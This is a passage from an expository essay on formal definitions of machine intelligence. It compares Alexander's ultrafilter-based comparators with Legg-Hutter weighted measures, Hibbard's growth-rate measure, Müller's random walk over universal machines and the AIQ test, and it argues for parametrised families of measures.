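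The proof divides the environments into those that start with an even observation and those that start with an odd one. One of these groups is winning. If the even group is winning, then by the fourth condition, so is the smaller group of even environments in which A earns more than A′. In those environments, the first team acts as A and the second acts as A′, so the first team earns more. If the odd group is winning, the same argument works with B and B′.

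Weighted averages lack this property. Suppose the two groups have equal weight and the agents earn the following:

| | Even group | Odd group | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Team of A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and B each have a better average than their rivals, but their team has a worse average than the rivals' team. Alexander leaves open whether the Legg-Hutter measure has the property. The measure lacks it on at least some reference machines, because a variant of Hibbard's construction can give two environments like these a quarter of the weight each and give the rest almost none.

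This isn't clearly an objection to weighted averages. The team in the table uses each member exactly where that member is weak, so it deserves its low score. The comparators avoid such cases only because they always ignore one of the two groups. If the even group is winning, A is less intelligent than A′, so the theorem doesn't apply.

A more general kind of team chooses between A and B only when they first disagree. Until then, it acts as both would. If the history at that point is in a fixed set, the team follows A from then on, and otherwise it follows B. By Proposition 15, such a team is always exactly as intelligent as A or exactly as intelligent as B. In every environment, the team acts either as A would or as B would. If the environments in which it acts as A would are winning, it is as intelligent as A. If they are not, the remaining environments are winning, and it is as intelligent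 as B.

This is odd, because a team that follows the right member in each environment ought to be better than both. In the opening example, A earned 0.9 and 0.3, and B earned 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose a list contains infinitely many environments of each kind, and the first observation in each environment shows its kind. A team can then follow A in the first kind and B in the second, and earn 0.9 and 0.6. It never does worse than either member and does better than each in infinitely many environments. A weighted average that gives both kinds positive weight ranks the team above both members, but under every one of Alexander's comparators, the team ties with one of them.

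On a list like this, then, the comparators do not respect dominance. They guarantee a higher rank only to an agent that is ahead in a winning set of environments. By the same reasoning, a program that could recognise a thousand kinds of task and hand each to the best available specialist would rank level with one of its specialists. This is hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's idea that intelligence involves success in a wide range of environments.

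Alexander explains the result with an aphorism: "Looking like Lincoln to Lincoln-voters is enough to get you elected". He also points out that the Legg-Hutter measure can behave similarly. If every environment that starts with an odd observation has a long program on the reference machine, the first kind of team scores about the same as A. But that requires a contrived machine and makes the scores only approximately equal, whereas the comparators give an exact tie for any ultrafilter.

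Proposition 16 follows from Proposition 15. If A and B are each more intelligent than both A′ and B′, then a team of A and B is more intelligent than a team of A′ and B′ that uses the same set of histories. This condition is stronger than Proposition 13's, since each member of the better team must be more intelligent than both members of the other.

### An ultrafilter that nobody can specify

Free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can give an example of one. Every proof that they exist is non-constructive, and the standard axioms of set theory are not enough without the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist but gives no way to build them. Alexander suggests that this partly vindicates scholars who think that intelligence cannot be defined. But the same difficulty arises for every free ultrafilter on the whole numbers, whatever the numbers stand for, so it has little to do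 with intelligence.

Alexander and Pedersen, who use a free ultrafilter for their hyperreal scores, answer this objection by pointing out that nobody can compute the Legg-Hutter score either. However, naming a reference machine gives every agent a definite score, even if nobody can calculate it. Two people who name the same machine are therefore talking about the same ranking, but they cannot name a free ultrafilter in the same way.

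Mihara (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, avoids the problem by considering only computable sets, for which a program can decide whether any given number is a member. He goes through these sets in a fixed order, accepting a set if its intersection with all the sets accepted so far is infinite and rejecting it otherwise. The accepted sets meet the four conditions when only computable sets are considered, and no voter wins alone.

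Mihara's example is concrete, but the order in which the sets appear is a further choice. Between the even numbers and the odd numbers, whichever set comes first wins. No program can apply the rule unaided, because it requires knowing whether certain sets are infinite. Mihara proved in 1997 that, in this setting, any rule that a program can carry out has a dictator if it meets unanimity and independence.

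Mihara's rule would also leave some agents unranked. Suppose environment n runs the nth computer program and, if that program stops, gives a reward of 1 to an agent whose first action was 1. An agent that starts with 1 then beats an agent that starts with 0 in exactly the environments whose programs stop. No program can decide which environments those are, so the set is not computable and the rule does not rank the two agents. This problem goes away if every environment ends after a known number of steps and the agents are computable, because a program can then run both agents and compare their total rewards.

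### No finite test matters

Since no finite set of environments is winning, changing an agent's results in finitely many environments never changes its rank. An agent could earn nothing in the first billion environments and still tie with an agent that excels in those billion, as long as the two do equally well in the rest. People can test agents in only finitely many environments, so no test result, however one-sided, can settle a comparison.

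The Legg-Hutter measure has the opposite problem. Its weights add up to at most 1, so for any margin of error, some finite set of environments determines every agent's score to within that margin. Alexander objects that this biases the measure towards simple environments. His comparators remove this bias, but they ignore every environment that anyone will ever encounter. For comparing actual agents, this seems the worse fault. Alexander describes his comparators as purely theoretical and of no use for concrete calculations.

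One agent ranks above another under every free ultrafilter if it earns more in all but finitely many environments, and only then, because any infinite set of environments is a winning coalition under some free ultrafilter. If the list contains all computable environments, this never happens for two deterministic agents that act differently after some history that both can reach. For either agent, an environment can reward the action that agent takes at that point, as Leike and Hutter's buddy environments do, and varying the size of the reward gives infinitely many such environments. Each agent therefore earns more than the other in infinitely many environments and ranks first under some free ultrafilter. So the choice of ultrafilter can reverse the order of any such pair, as the choice of reference machine could.

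### Invisible dictators

Very small groups of environments decide the result under a free ultrafilter, although no single environment does. Alexander describes a list of environments for comparing chess players, in which an agent plays White and then Black against each of an endless series of chess programs. Under the ultrafilter, either the set of games as White is winning or the set of games as Black is. If the White set is winning, results as Black never affect the ranking.

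The winning half can be split again, for instance by whether the opponent's number is even or odd, and again exactly one part wins. After twenty such splits, about one game in a million decides every comparison. The splitting can continue forever, making the winning sets as sparse as one likes, but they never shrink to a single game. Kirman and Sondermann call this an "invisible dictator" because the comparator behaves as if one voter decided everything, though no voter on the list does.

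Mihara does not consider this objection fatal. He interprets a voter as a person in one possible state of the world, so a rule that follows a small group may just be ignoring unlikely states. One could similarly argue that a comparator should ignore environments an agent is unlikely to meet.

A free ultrafilter does not do that. If each environment on an infinite list has some probability and the probabilities add up to 1, finitely many environments account for 99.9 per cent of the total. Those are the environments an agent is likely to meet, but a free ultrafilter gives them no influence. It is more natural to see the ultrafilter as Alexander does, as one parameter that stands in for many choices his model leaves open.

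### Moving agents between frameworks

Researchers also set up the reward model in different ways. Alexander's agents and environments are deterministic, while Legg and Hutter's may be random. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) ask when a comparison of agents in one such framework still holds in another.

They define a translation as a pair of conversions. One turns each agent of the old framework into an agent of the new one, and the other turns each environment of the new framework into an environment of the old one. A converted agent must do worse than another in a new environment exactly when its original does worse than the other's original in the corresponding old environment. They also exclude trivial cases in which the converted agents all earn the same as one another, or in which each earns the same in every environment. A simple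 example of a translation goes from a framework that allows all whole-number rewards to one that allows only even ones. The converted agent halves each reward it receives and then acts as the original would.

Alexander and Pedersen prove that a translation preserves rankings made by voting. For any ultrafilter on the new environments, there is a matching one on the old environments that puts the original agents in the same order. They have not been able to prove a similar result for the Legg-Hutter measure. The guarantee is also limited, because only old environments that correspond to new ones influence the ranking under the matching ultrafilter. For example, if deterministic agents move from a framework with random environments to one without them, their order stays the same only if no environment involving chance influenced the original comparison.

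The paper then considers four frameworks, which differ in whether they allow random agents and whether they allow random environments. It reports that five of the twelve possible translations between them exist. Because a deterministic agent is a special case of a random one, agents can move to a framework that allows random agents. Environments convert in the opposite direction, so agents can also move from a framework that allows random environments to one that excludes them. Each of the five translations makes one or both of these changes.

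Four of the other seven would turn random agents into deterministic ones, but this cannot always keep the agents in the right order. Two agents that earn different amounts in some environment can be mixed by following one with some probability and the other the rest of the time. Varying the probability gives infinitely many agents whose expected rewards all lie between those of the original two. In a framework without chance and with whole-number rewards, every total is a whole number, and only finitely many whole numbers lie between any two, so the mixtures cannot all have different totals.

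The proof for the remaining three is less secure. It assumes that a translation preserves comparisons of one agent's results in different environments. The definition requires only that some converted agent do worse in one environment than in another, not that the original agent's results follow the same order. Under that definition, crude translations do exist in these cases. For example, one translation converts each deterministic agent into one that endlessly repeats the action the original would take after a certain first observation. It converts each random environment into a simple one that starts with that observation and gives higher rewards to actions whose endless repetition would have done better in the random environment. This preserves every comparison that a translation has to preserve, but it discards almost everything about the agent. The existence of a translation is therefore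 weak evidence that two frameworks are equivalent.

With whole-number rewards, no translation of this kind carries agents from a framework with chance, like Legg and Hutter's, to one without it, like the one Alexander used in 2019. The impossibility results also depend on rewards being whole numbers, and Alexander and Pedersen do not know whether the results hold when rewards can be fractions. The lack of a translation does not prove that rankings must change, since a translation is only one way of preserving them.

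## The argument for parametrised families

Weights, discount rates, units of reward and ultrafilters can all reverse the order of two agents. One could keep looking for the right settings. Or one could write the setting into the definition, and say only that A is more intelligent than B relative to w. The definition then describes a parametrised family, which is a set of measures or comparators of one form, with one member for each setting of w. The argument for doing this has four premises:

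1. Comparing the intelligence of two agents requires combining their results over many environments.
2. Combining results requires choices, and different choices can put the agents in different orders.
3. The concept of intelligence does not force those choices.
4. If something unavoidably depends on arbitrary choices, its definition should include those choices as explicit parameters.

If all four are true, a definition of "more intelligent" should have explicit parameters.

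### The premises

Premise 1 would be false if a single well-chosen environment could measure intelligence on its own. Alexander's agent that repeats another's recorded actions shows that no environment without randomness can. An environment with randomness can, in a sense. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* proves that, under fairly weak conditions, a weighted measure gives every agent exactly its expected score in one particular environment. That environment behaves as though it drew one of the original environments at the start, with the weights as probabilities, and then ran it to the end. With weights of one third and two thirds in the opening example, agent A would get 0.9 a third of the time and 0.3 otherwise, for an average of 0.5, which is its weighted score. Copying recorded actions fails here because the next draw may be different. But premise 1 still holds,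 because the random draw combines the results from the original environments, and choosing such an environment means choosing the weights.

The reversal theorems establish premise 2 for weights, and the example of the slow learner and the steady agent establishes it for discounting. The premise doesn't require every choice to affect the ranking of every pair of agents. Agent C, for example, came last whatever the weights.

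Premise 3 is harder to assess, because the concept of intelligence does limit what can count as a measure of it. It excludes running speed, and it seems to exclude any measure that ignores how fast an agent learns, but it still leaves many choices open. Alexander imagines a world chess champion aboard the sinking Titanic, who will almost certainly never play again. He thinks one could either count chess towards the champion's intelligence or leave it out, and he chooses to count it. The same choice arises for every environment that an agent will never meet.

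Someone who accepts Dorr and colleagues' view of comparatives might object that one of the three possible answers is always true, even if nobody can find out which, so the meaning of the word does settle the matter. But the argument needs only the weaker premise that nothing anyone can find out about the concept singles out one way of combining results, since someone writing a definition cannot use a fact that nobody can know.

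Premise 4 comes from Alexander's 2019 paper, where he replies to readers who think his comparators should discount later rewards. He says a philosopher should define a comparator "with those choices parametrized away, rather than embedding them within the definition itself". Alexander doesn't argue for this, but there are good arguments for it. If the weights are hidden in a definition, two people who differ only about weights will think they disagree about the agents. If the weights are explicit, someone with another purpose can change them without changing anything else, and theorists can look for results that hold for all settings. Legg and Hutter had a different aim, a measure that would ideally be "formally expressed, objective, and practically realisable". A measure with an explicit parameter can still be objective in one sense, since everyone who uses the same setting gets the same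 ranking.

A theorist can sometimes avoid an arbitrary choice by idealising. Alexander's agents play for ever, and he defends this by comparing them with Turing machines, which have unlimited memory so that computer scientists don't have to decide how much memory a computer has. But idealising can also remove something important, as when averaging over an endless run avoids the choice of a horizon but makes the speed of learning irrelevant.

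Alexander also offers some evidence for families. People find many cases of intelligence hard to compare, and he says that different members of his family of measures may measure different types of intelligence, so one agent can rank above another by one measure and below it by a different one. This counts against a single fixed measure, which would have to rank Kamp's Smith and Jones the same way in every conversation. It is weaker evidence against the other explanations, since vagueness and partial orderings also account for the hard cases. Each member of Alexander's family also ranks every pair of agents, so incomparability appears only across several members.

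### A family based on growth rates

In 2011, Hibbard proposed a very different measure of intelligence, based on a guessing game between two computer programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time and then see each other's choice. The predictor wins if the digits match, and otherwise the evader wins. If the predictor wins every round from some point on, it has learned the evader. No predictor can learn every evader, because an evader with enough computing time can compute that predictor's next choice and pick the other digit.

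Hibbard therefore classified evaders by running time, meaning the largest number of steps an evader might need in each round. He took a list of functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each never smaller than the one before. A predictor's score is the highest m for which it learns every evader whose running time is eventually below f<sub>m</sub>. Hibbard built the functions from a 1960 list of the primitive recursive functions, a large class of computable functions that includes almost all the familiar ones.

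In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), Alexander and Hibbard argue that this measure combines two ideas. One is that a predictor's intelligence depends on how fast running times can grow among the evaders it can learn. The other is a particular way of measuring growth, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". Replacing it with any other way of measuring growth gives another measure or classification of the same form.

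The choice can affect the order of two predictors as well as their scores. The paper does not prove this, but it follows from its methods. Take two functions, f and g, that keep overtaking each other by enormous margins. For any computable function, Alexander and Hibbard construct a predictor that learns every evader whose running time is eventually below that function. Let P be the predictor for f and Q the one for g. An evader can play simply until a round where g is far ahead, use the extra time to compute P's next choice, do the opposite, and repeat this whenever g is far ahead again. Its running time stays below g, and P never learns it. Another evader can do the same to Q while staying below f. P would therefore score at least 1 and Q would score 0 if Hibbard's list started with f, while Q would score at least 1 and P would score 0 if it started with g.

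Alexander and Hibbard consider several other ways to measure growth. One is big-O notation, which computer scientists use to classify running times. It ignores constant factors, so a running time of 5n² steps is O(n²). That running time is also O(n³), because n³ grows faster than n². A predictor gets the label O(f) if it learns every evader whose running time is O(f), so it can have many labels at once.

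Another method uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω² and ω<sup>ω</sup>. The method gives each ordinal a function to compare running times with. In the slow-growing hierarchy, each step up adds 1 to the function, so that ω gets n, ω + 1 gets n + 1, ω² gets n² and ω<sup>ω</sup> gets n<sup>n</sup>. In the fast-growing hierarchy, each step up applies the previous function n times, so 0 gets n + 1, 1 gets 2n and 2 gets n·2<sup>n</sup>. The slow hierarchy makes finer distinctions, but the fast one can distinguish between stronger predictors before it runs out of functions and scores all the remaining predictors as infinite.

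The last two methods use the hyperreal numbers and the surreal numbers, a still larger system that contains them.

| Way of measuring growth | A predictor's result | Remaining choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hibbard's original | A whole number or infinity | The list of functions |
| Big-O | A set of labels | None |
| Slow- or fast-growing hierarchy | An ordinal or infinity | The rule for each step, the route to ordinals such as ω, and where to stop |
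| Hyperreal numbers | A set of lower bounds | A free ultrafilter |
| Surreal numbers | One surreal number | A free ultrafilter and a way of placing the hyperreals among the surreals |

The Big-O method needs no further choice, but it leaves some predictors unranked. If f and g overtake each other by large enough margins, predictors like P and Q can each have a label that the other lacks. The surreal method gives every predictor a single number and makes the finest distinctions, but it requires two choices.

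Alexander and Hibbard prove that real numbers, though simpler, cannot adequately measure how fast functions grow. Suppose that faster-growing functions always got higher real numbers, with no upper limit. Then there would be a function with a number above 1, another with a number above 2, and so on. A new function whose value at n is the sum of the first n functions' values at n outgrows every function on this list. Its number would therefore have to be larger than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

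The game is also a choice. Alexander and Hibbard do not claim that it yields "the one true intelligence measure", and they say one could just as well tell an AI system to play chess and use its Elo rating. Their family has a parameter for growth but not for the task.

### Units, frames of reference and weights

Lengths and times also depend on parameters, but they are still meaningful. A door 2 metres high is about 6.56 feet high, and a person 1.8 metres tall is about 5.91 feet tall. Changing the unit multiplies every length by the same number, so the door is taller than the person in any unit. The overall scale of the weights in an intelligence measure is a parameter of this kind, since doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

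A frame of reference can change an order. In special relativity, which of two events happened first may depend on how the observer is moving. Suppose that one event happens t seconds after another and x light-seconds away from it, a light-second being the distance that light travels in a second. An observer who moves in the direction from the earlier event to the later one, at a fraction v of the speed of light, measures

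$$t' = \frac{t - vx}{\sqrt{1 - v^2}}, \qquad x' = \frac{x - vt}{\sqrt{1 - v^2}}.$$

If t is 1, x is 2 and v is 0.8, then t′ is −1 and x′ is 2, so the order of the events is reversed for this observer. If the events are only half a light-second apart, t′ is 1, and no speed below that of light can make it negative.

Physicists accept this because each observer can use the formulas to calculate what any other observer will measure. The quantity t² − x² is also invariant, meaning that it is the same for all observers. In the example, it is 1 − 4 = −3 for both observers. When it is positive, as it is for the events half a light-second apart, all observers agree on which event came first.

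Changing the weighting of environments, like changing the frame of reference, can change an order, but converting results between weightings is much harder. When w is 3/7, A and B both score about 0.557, and nobody could work out from these scores alone that A leads by 0.60 to 0.55 when w is 1/2. Relativity has a similar limitation, since nobody can calculate t′ from t without knowing x. But an event's time and three spatial coordinates in one frame are enough to calculate them in any other. With two environments, an agent's scores under two different weightings are enough. For example, A's scores of 0.5 when w is 1/3 and 0.6 when w is 1/2 imply that it scores 0.9 in the first environment and 0.3 in the second. A thousand environments would require scores under a thousand weightings, and no finite number would be enough for an infinite list.

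An observer's motion also determines which reference frame applies, whereas nothing about an agent determines a weighting. The purposes of the person comparing agents might determine one.

### What all members agree on

The agents' values in the separate environments are invariants of a kind, since they do not depend on the weights. But the list of values is infinitely long and does not rank the agents. In relativity, all observers agree on the order of many pairs of events. The counterpart here would be pairs of agents that have the same order under every weighting, but this would require one agent to dominate the other, which never happens over all computable environments.

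Some theorems hold for every weighting, however. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* proves several of them using mixtures of agents. A mixture behaves as though it picked one of its members at random at the start and acted as that member throughout. The formal model gives an agent no memory except the history, so the mixture cannot store which member was picked. Instead, it uses its past actions as evidence about which member it is. An even mixture of "always 0" and "always 1" chooses its first action by a fair coin toss and then repeats that action for ever.

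Under every weighted measure, a mixture's score is the average of its members' scores, weighted by their probabilities in the lottery. An even mixture of A and B scores 0.7 in the first environment and 0.45 in the second. With equal weights, its overall score is 0.575, between B's 0.55 and A's 0.60. When w is one third, B scores higher than A, and the mixture's 0.533 is still between their scores.

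It follows that an agent which chooses at random can never outscore all of its close neighbours. Suppose that at some point an agent goes left half the time. It scores the same as an even mixture of two similar agents, one that goes left 60 per cent of the time at that point and one that does so 40 per cent of the time. It therefore cannot score higher than both. An agent that does outscore all its close neighbours must be deterministic in every situation it can reach, whatever the weights. (Neighbours that behave identically in all those situations don't count.)

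In 2019, Alexander expected that any theorem about the Legg-Hutter measure that did not depend on its specific choices "would surely be weak". The mixture theorems, which he co-authored, partly confirm this. They are exact and fairly surprising, but they relate an agent to its own variants and combinations, and do not settle which of two separately designed agents is more intelligent.

The theorems also depend on the family. Alexander's theorem about the simplest kind of team, for example, holds for his voting comparators but not for weighted averages. The choice of family therefore affects rankings too, and premise 4 seems to apply to it. One could merge the two families and add a parameter that selects between them, but fewer theorems hold throughout a larger family. At some point a theorist has to fix the form of the definition and defend it.

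### If every agent can come near the top

Leike and Hutter proved that any computable agent's score can be brought arbitrarily close to the maximum by choosing a suitable machine. Calling an agent highly intelligent relative to an unspecified machine is therefore almost uninformative, which is a reason to name the machine. Similarly, any steadily moving train is at rest in some frame of reference, but it is informative to say that it is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. The result is a stronger objection to the family as a whole, because if its members agree about almost nothing, the family cannot help anyone who has not yet chosen a member.

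A defender can restrict the family and prove what holds for every member that remains. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* takes this approach and allows negative rewards. Each agent has a dual, which acts as the agent would if every reward had the opposite sign. A machine is symmetric if every environment is as complex as its mirror image, in which all rewards change sign. One can make a suitable machine symmetric by requiring every program to start with the keyword POS or NEG, where NEG reverses the sign of every reward.

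On every symmetric machine, an agent and its dual have opposite scores, and an agent that ignores rewards scores 0. An agent that does nothing therefore scores halfway between the highest and lowest possible scores, and it cannot come first unless all agents tie.

This restriction has some independent support. Suppose we require only that an agent score 0 if swapping rewards and punishments would not change its behaviour. The mixture theorems imply that, for every weighted measure, this seemingly weaker requirement is equivalent to requiring that duals have opposite scores. An even mixture of an agent and its dual behaves the same after the swap, so it must score 0. Its score is also the average of the agent's score and the dual's, so those two scores must be opposite.

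Symmetric machines can still disagree about which of two agents ranks higher. Consider the earlier learner, which repeats an action that paid and otherwise switches, the contrarian, which does the reverse, and the agent that always goes left. All three go left first. At each of two steps, one direction now earns 0.5 and the other loses 0.5. Their total rewards are:

| Direction that pays at each step | Learner | Always left | Contrarian |
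| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, right (its mirror image) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Left, right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, left (its mirror image) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

On a symmetric machine, an environment and its mirror image have the same weight. If only these four environments matter, the learner comes first when the upper pair has more weight, and the contrarian comes first when the lower pair does. The agent that always goes left comes in the middle either way. Each order occurs on a symmetric machine made by adding the keywords POS and NEG to one of Hibbard's machines. Symmetry settles the place of the agent that ignores its rewards, but not whether learning from them in the usual way is better than doing the opposite. Excluding the machines that favour the contrarian would require a further argument.

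### Talking past each other

If Ann and Ben use different weightings, Ann can be right that agent A is more intelligent and Ben can be right that agent B is. They then don't seem to disagree, although both probably think they do.

Naming the parameter at least shows them where they differ. If both know the four results in the opening example and that A ranks higher when w is above 3/7, they can only disagree about w. That may be a real disagreement, for example if they have to choose one of the two agents for a job. A definition with w fixed at 1/2 would not resolve it, because Ben could reject the definition.

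This argument is less convincing as an account of ordinary speech. Someone who says that an adult human is more intelligent than a rat doesn't seem to be making an incomplete claim. A definition with a parameter is better understood as an exact replacement for an everyday concept, in Carnap's sense, to be used when the differences between reasonable weightings matter.

### The catch-all parameter

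Alexander's own parameter, the free ultrafilter, does not fit his principle well. He writes that it "hides within it many complicated choices and parameters", including those about discounting. He compares this to replacing a product of several physical constants with one new constant. He suggests that someone could choose an ultrafilter that favours environments whose rewards taper off exponentially.

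Two quantities can be replaced by their product if only the product matters. For example, astronomers can calculate a planet's orbit from the product of the Sun's mass and the gravitational constant without knowing either one. But a person may want to change how much later rewards count without changing how much risk is acceptable. Two people with different ultrafilters cannot tell whether they disagree about later rewards or about risk, or even say which ultrafilters they are using.

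This hardly matters for proving theorems, because a theorem about all ultrafilters does not require anyone to specify one. Specifying an ultrafilter in part would help with comparing agents. A person could name some sets of environments that must count as winning, such as the set of all environments whose rewards taper off at a certain rate, and leave the rest open. If every finite collection of the named sets has infinitely many environments in common, at least one free ultrafilter counts all the named sets as winning. One agent then definitely ranks above another if it does so under every such ultrafilter. Many pairs would remain unranked, but the choices behind the other rankings would be explicit. Separate parameters, such as a weighting and a discount factor, are simpler still, because anyone can change one and see how the rankings change.

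### Unforced choices with good reasons

The argument is weakest between premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 is that the concept doesn't force the choices, but premise 4 is about arbitrary choices, and an unforced choice can have good reasons behind it. For example, mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water differ slightly in between, so temperature readings once depended on the choice of liquid. In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that does not depend on any particular substance. The everyday concept of temperature didn't force physicists to adopt such a scale, but they had good reasons to, and it would be perverse to insist that a definition of temperature keep the liquid as a parameter.

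Whether the choices behind an intelligence ranking are like this depends on the reasons for them. The two employers described earlier had good reason to use different weights because their work differed. Such reasons support a parameter because they explain which setting to use for which purpose. A reason that applied to every purpose would support building the choice into the definition. Occam's razor may be one, but it only narrows the range of weights.

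The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its fourth premise suggests. A definition of "more intelligent" should leave a parameter open until someone gives a reason, valid for any purpose, to choose one setting. It can still include a recommended default, as long as people can see and change it.

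## Attempts to single out one correct measure

Several proposals try to supply such a reason. To succeed, a proposal has to pick out a single measure without relying on another choice of the same kind as the one it replaces.

### Simple machines

Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the reference machine's states and symbols, but this still leaves a choice, because a designer can trade states for symbols. Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that a universal Turing machine needs only two states if it has enough symbols, and only two symbols if it has enough states. Minimizing states therefore favours a different machine than minimizing symbols does.

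A machine's table of states and symbols also doesn't determine how to write an environment's history on the tape or how to read a reward from it. Two testers who use the same table with different conventions can get different program lengths for the same environment, and so give it different weights.

Limiting the machines to, say, ten states and ten symbols leaves a finite list. A tester could average the weights over that list to get a single measure. But the limit of ten would be a choice, and so would counting every machine equally.

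The other suggestion was to require short translations to and from an ordinary machine U, which means choosing U first. Requiring only a group of machines that all translate into one another in, say, 100 bits would avoid choosing U, but it would not rule out strange machines. For example, a machine with a million random digits built into it forms such a group with slight variants that contain the same digits.

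### Müller's random walk

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looks for a standard that doesn't require choosing a machine first. He begins with a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal computer that receives random bits as its program outputs this string with a probability of about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. A second computer could output the string when its program is "0" and imitate the ordinary computer when its program starts with "1". This computer would output the string with a probability of at least one half.

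The second computer can emulate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million to emulate the second. Müller suggests that unnatural computers are generally hard to emulate, so a computer chosen by random emulation would probably be a natural one.

To make this precise, he feeds a universal computer one bit of input. The computer that results, which is waiting for the rest of the input, counts as a new computer. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a computer that is also universal. If both do, a coin toss decides between them, and the procedure continues from there. This is a random walk through all universal computers. If the walk settled down, so that in the long run it spent a fixed share of its steps at each computer U, those shares μ(U) would be natural weights for the computers. The probability of a string s could then be an average over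 all of them,

$$P(s) = \sum_{U} \mu(U)\, P_U(s),$$

where P<sub>U</sub>(s) is its probability on U. Nobody would have to choose a reference machine, and the same average would give weights for environments.

Müller proves that the walk never settles down. He constructs an infinite series of universal computers, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which M<sub>i</sub> reads i bits. If all the bits are 0, it turns into an ordinary universal computer. Otherwise it turns into the next in the series. The chance of moving on is 1/2 from M₁, 3/4 from M₂, 7/8 from M₃ and so on, and the product of all these chances is about 0.29. A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least about a 29 per cent chance of never returning to it. Since every universal computer can emulate M₁, this can happen wherever the walk starts, and each computer's share of the steps shrinks towards zero.

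A second proof uses a symmetry. Suppose we rename the outputs of every computer by the same computable rule, for instance by swapping 0s and 1s. The renamed computers emulate one another exactly as the originals did, so a string and its new name must have the same probability. But different renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, which would all need the same positive probability. This is impossible because those probabilities would add up to infinity.

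Smaller sets of computers can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, any computer in the set that reads a chosen "reset" string starts to behave like a chosen computer U. If the string is two bits long, the version of U with the reset string gets at least a quarter of the total weight, so the distribution still depends on which U was chosen. Müller also proves that no such set is uniquely natural, because renaming the outputs of all its computers gives a different set whose distribution is just as good.

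He concludes that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must also fail. His example is a description of the gas in a box, which could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. The two formats are renamings of each other, and a given state of the gas may have a shorter program in one than in the other.

The theorems cover only Müller's own method, so the wider conclusion rests on the premise that every computable renaming is as good as any other. There is a good reason to exclude extreme renamings, such as one that swaps a million zeros with a million random digits, because the rule takes about a million bits to state. All ordinary machines agree on such cases. But this reason doesn't help with renamings that are simple on one ordinary machine and slightly less simple on another, and we saw earlier that a single bit can reverse a ranking.

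### Symmetric machines

A more modest approach is to require only certain symmetries. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter describe reference machines that give an environment and its mirror image equal weight. They offer this symmetry as an answer to Leike and Hutter's question about what makes a reference machine desirable.

The condition has good support but excludes little, because adding the keywords POS and NEG makes any machine symmetric. (This assumes a suitable code for histories and rewards, which is another convention to fix.) Every strange machine therefore has a symmetric counterpart. On the counterpart of Hibbard's machine, the chosen environment μ and its mirror image each have weight 1/4, and all the others together have almost none. An agent then scores approximately

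$$\tfrac14\left(V_\mu^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\bar\pi}\right),$$

where π̄ is the agent's dual, which treats rewards as punishments. The ranking depends almost entirely on how far each agent outdoes its own dual in one environment of the tester's choice.

The condition is also fragile. On the machine that Alexander and Pedersen built around the Garden of Eden, only that environment differs in weight from its mirror image. If they had built it around an environment that gives a reward of 1 at the start and nothing afterwards, whatever the agent does, every agent that ignores rewards would score 1/4 instead of 0.

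Alexander and Hutter set an exercise on another symmetry, in which permuting the names of the actions leaves an environment's complexity unchanged. On a machine with this symmetry, an agent that always goes left scores the same as one that always goes right, as it surely should. But requiring more symmetries does not lead towards a single machine. If the weights had to stay the same under every computable renaming of environments, infinitely many environments would need equal weight, which is the problem Müller found with strings.

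Symmetry even adds a choice between ranking agents by their scores and ranking them by the absolute values of their scores. A person who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows the answers, and one could similarly argue that an agent with a very negative score is intelligent but wants punishment. That argument supports ranking by absolute value, which places an agent that scores −0.6 above one that scores 0.5. Alexander and Hutter regard the score as a valid measure of performance and its absolute value as a valid measure of the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction.

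### Choosing a machine for practical reasons

Shane Legg and Joel Veness picked a universal Turing machine and used it to run a test they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they write that no universal Turing machine is canonical. They expected the choice to matter, but hoped that a fairly natural machine would still give sensible results.

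The test generates environments by writing random programs. If a coin toss determines each bit, a program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so short programs automatically count for more. The estimated score of agent π is its average total reward over N sampled programs p₁ to p<sub>N</sub>:

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V_{p_i}^{\pi}.$$

AIQ avoids calculating the complexity of an environment, which would be infeasible for long programs. An earlier test that calculated complexity had to run more than two trillion programs to find it for one 15-symbol program. AIQ also counts every program for an environment, whereas the original measure counts only the shortest.

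The programs are written in BF, a language with eight one-character instructions, such as "move right" and "add one". Legg and Veness chose it mainly because it is easy to sample from. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, and they discard any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps between two of the agent's actions. The first symbol a program writes is the reward, which they scale to lie between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation. An extra bit at the start of the program serves the same purpose as POS and NEG, so an agent that acts at random scores 0.

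They tested six kinds of agent:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq records the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) and Q(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by building a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

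With 100,000 steps in each environment, the scores rose in the order of this list. Legg and Veness had expected this order and take it as a sign that the test gives sensible results.

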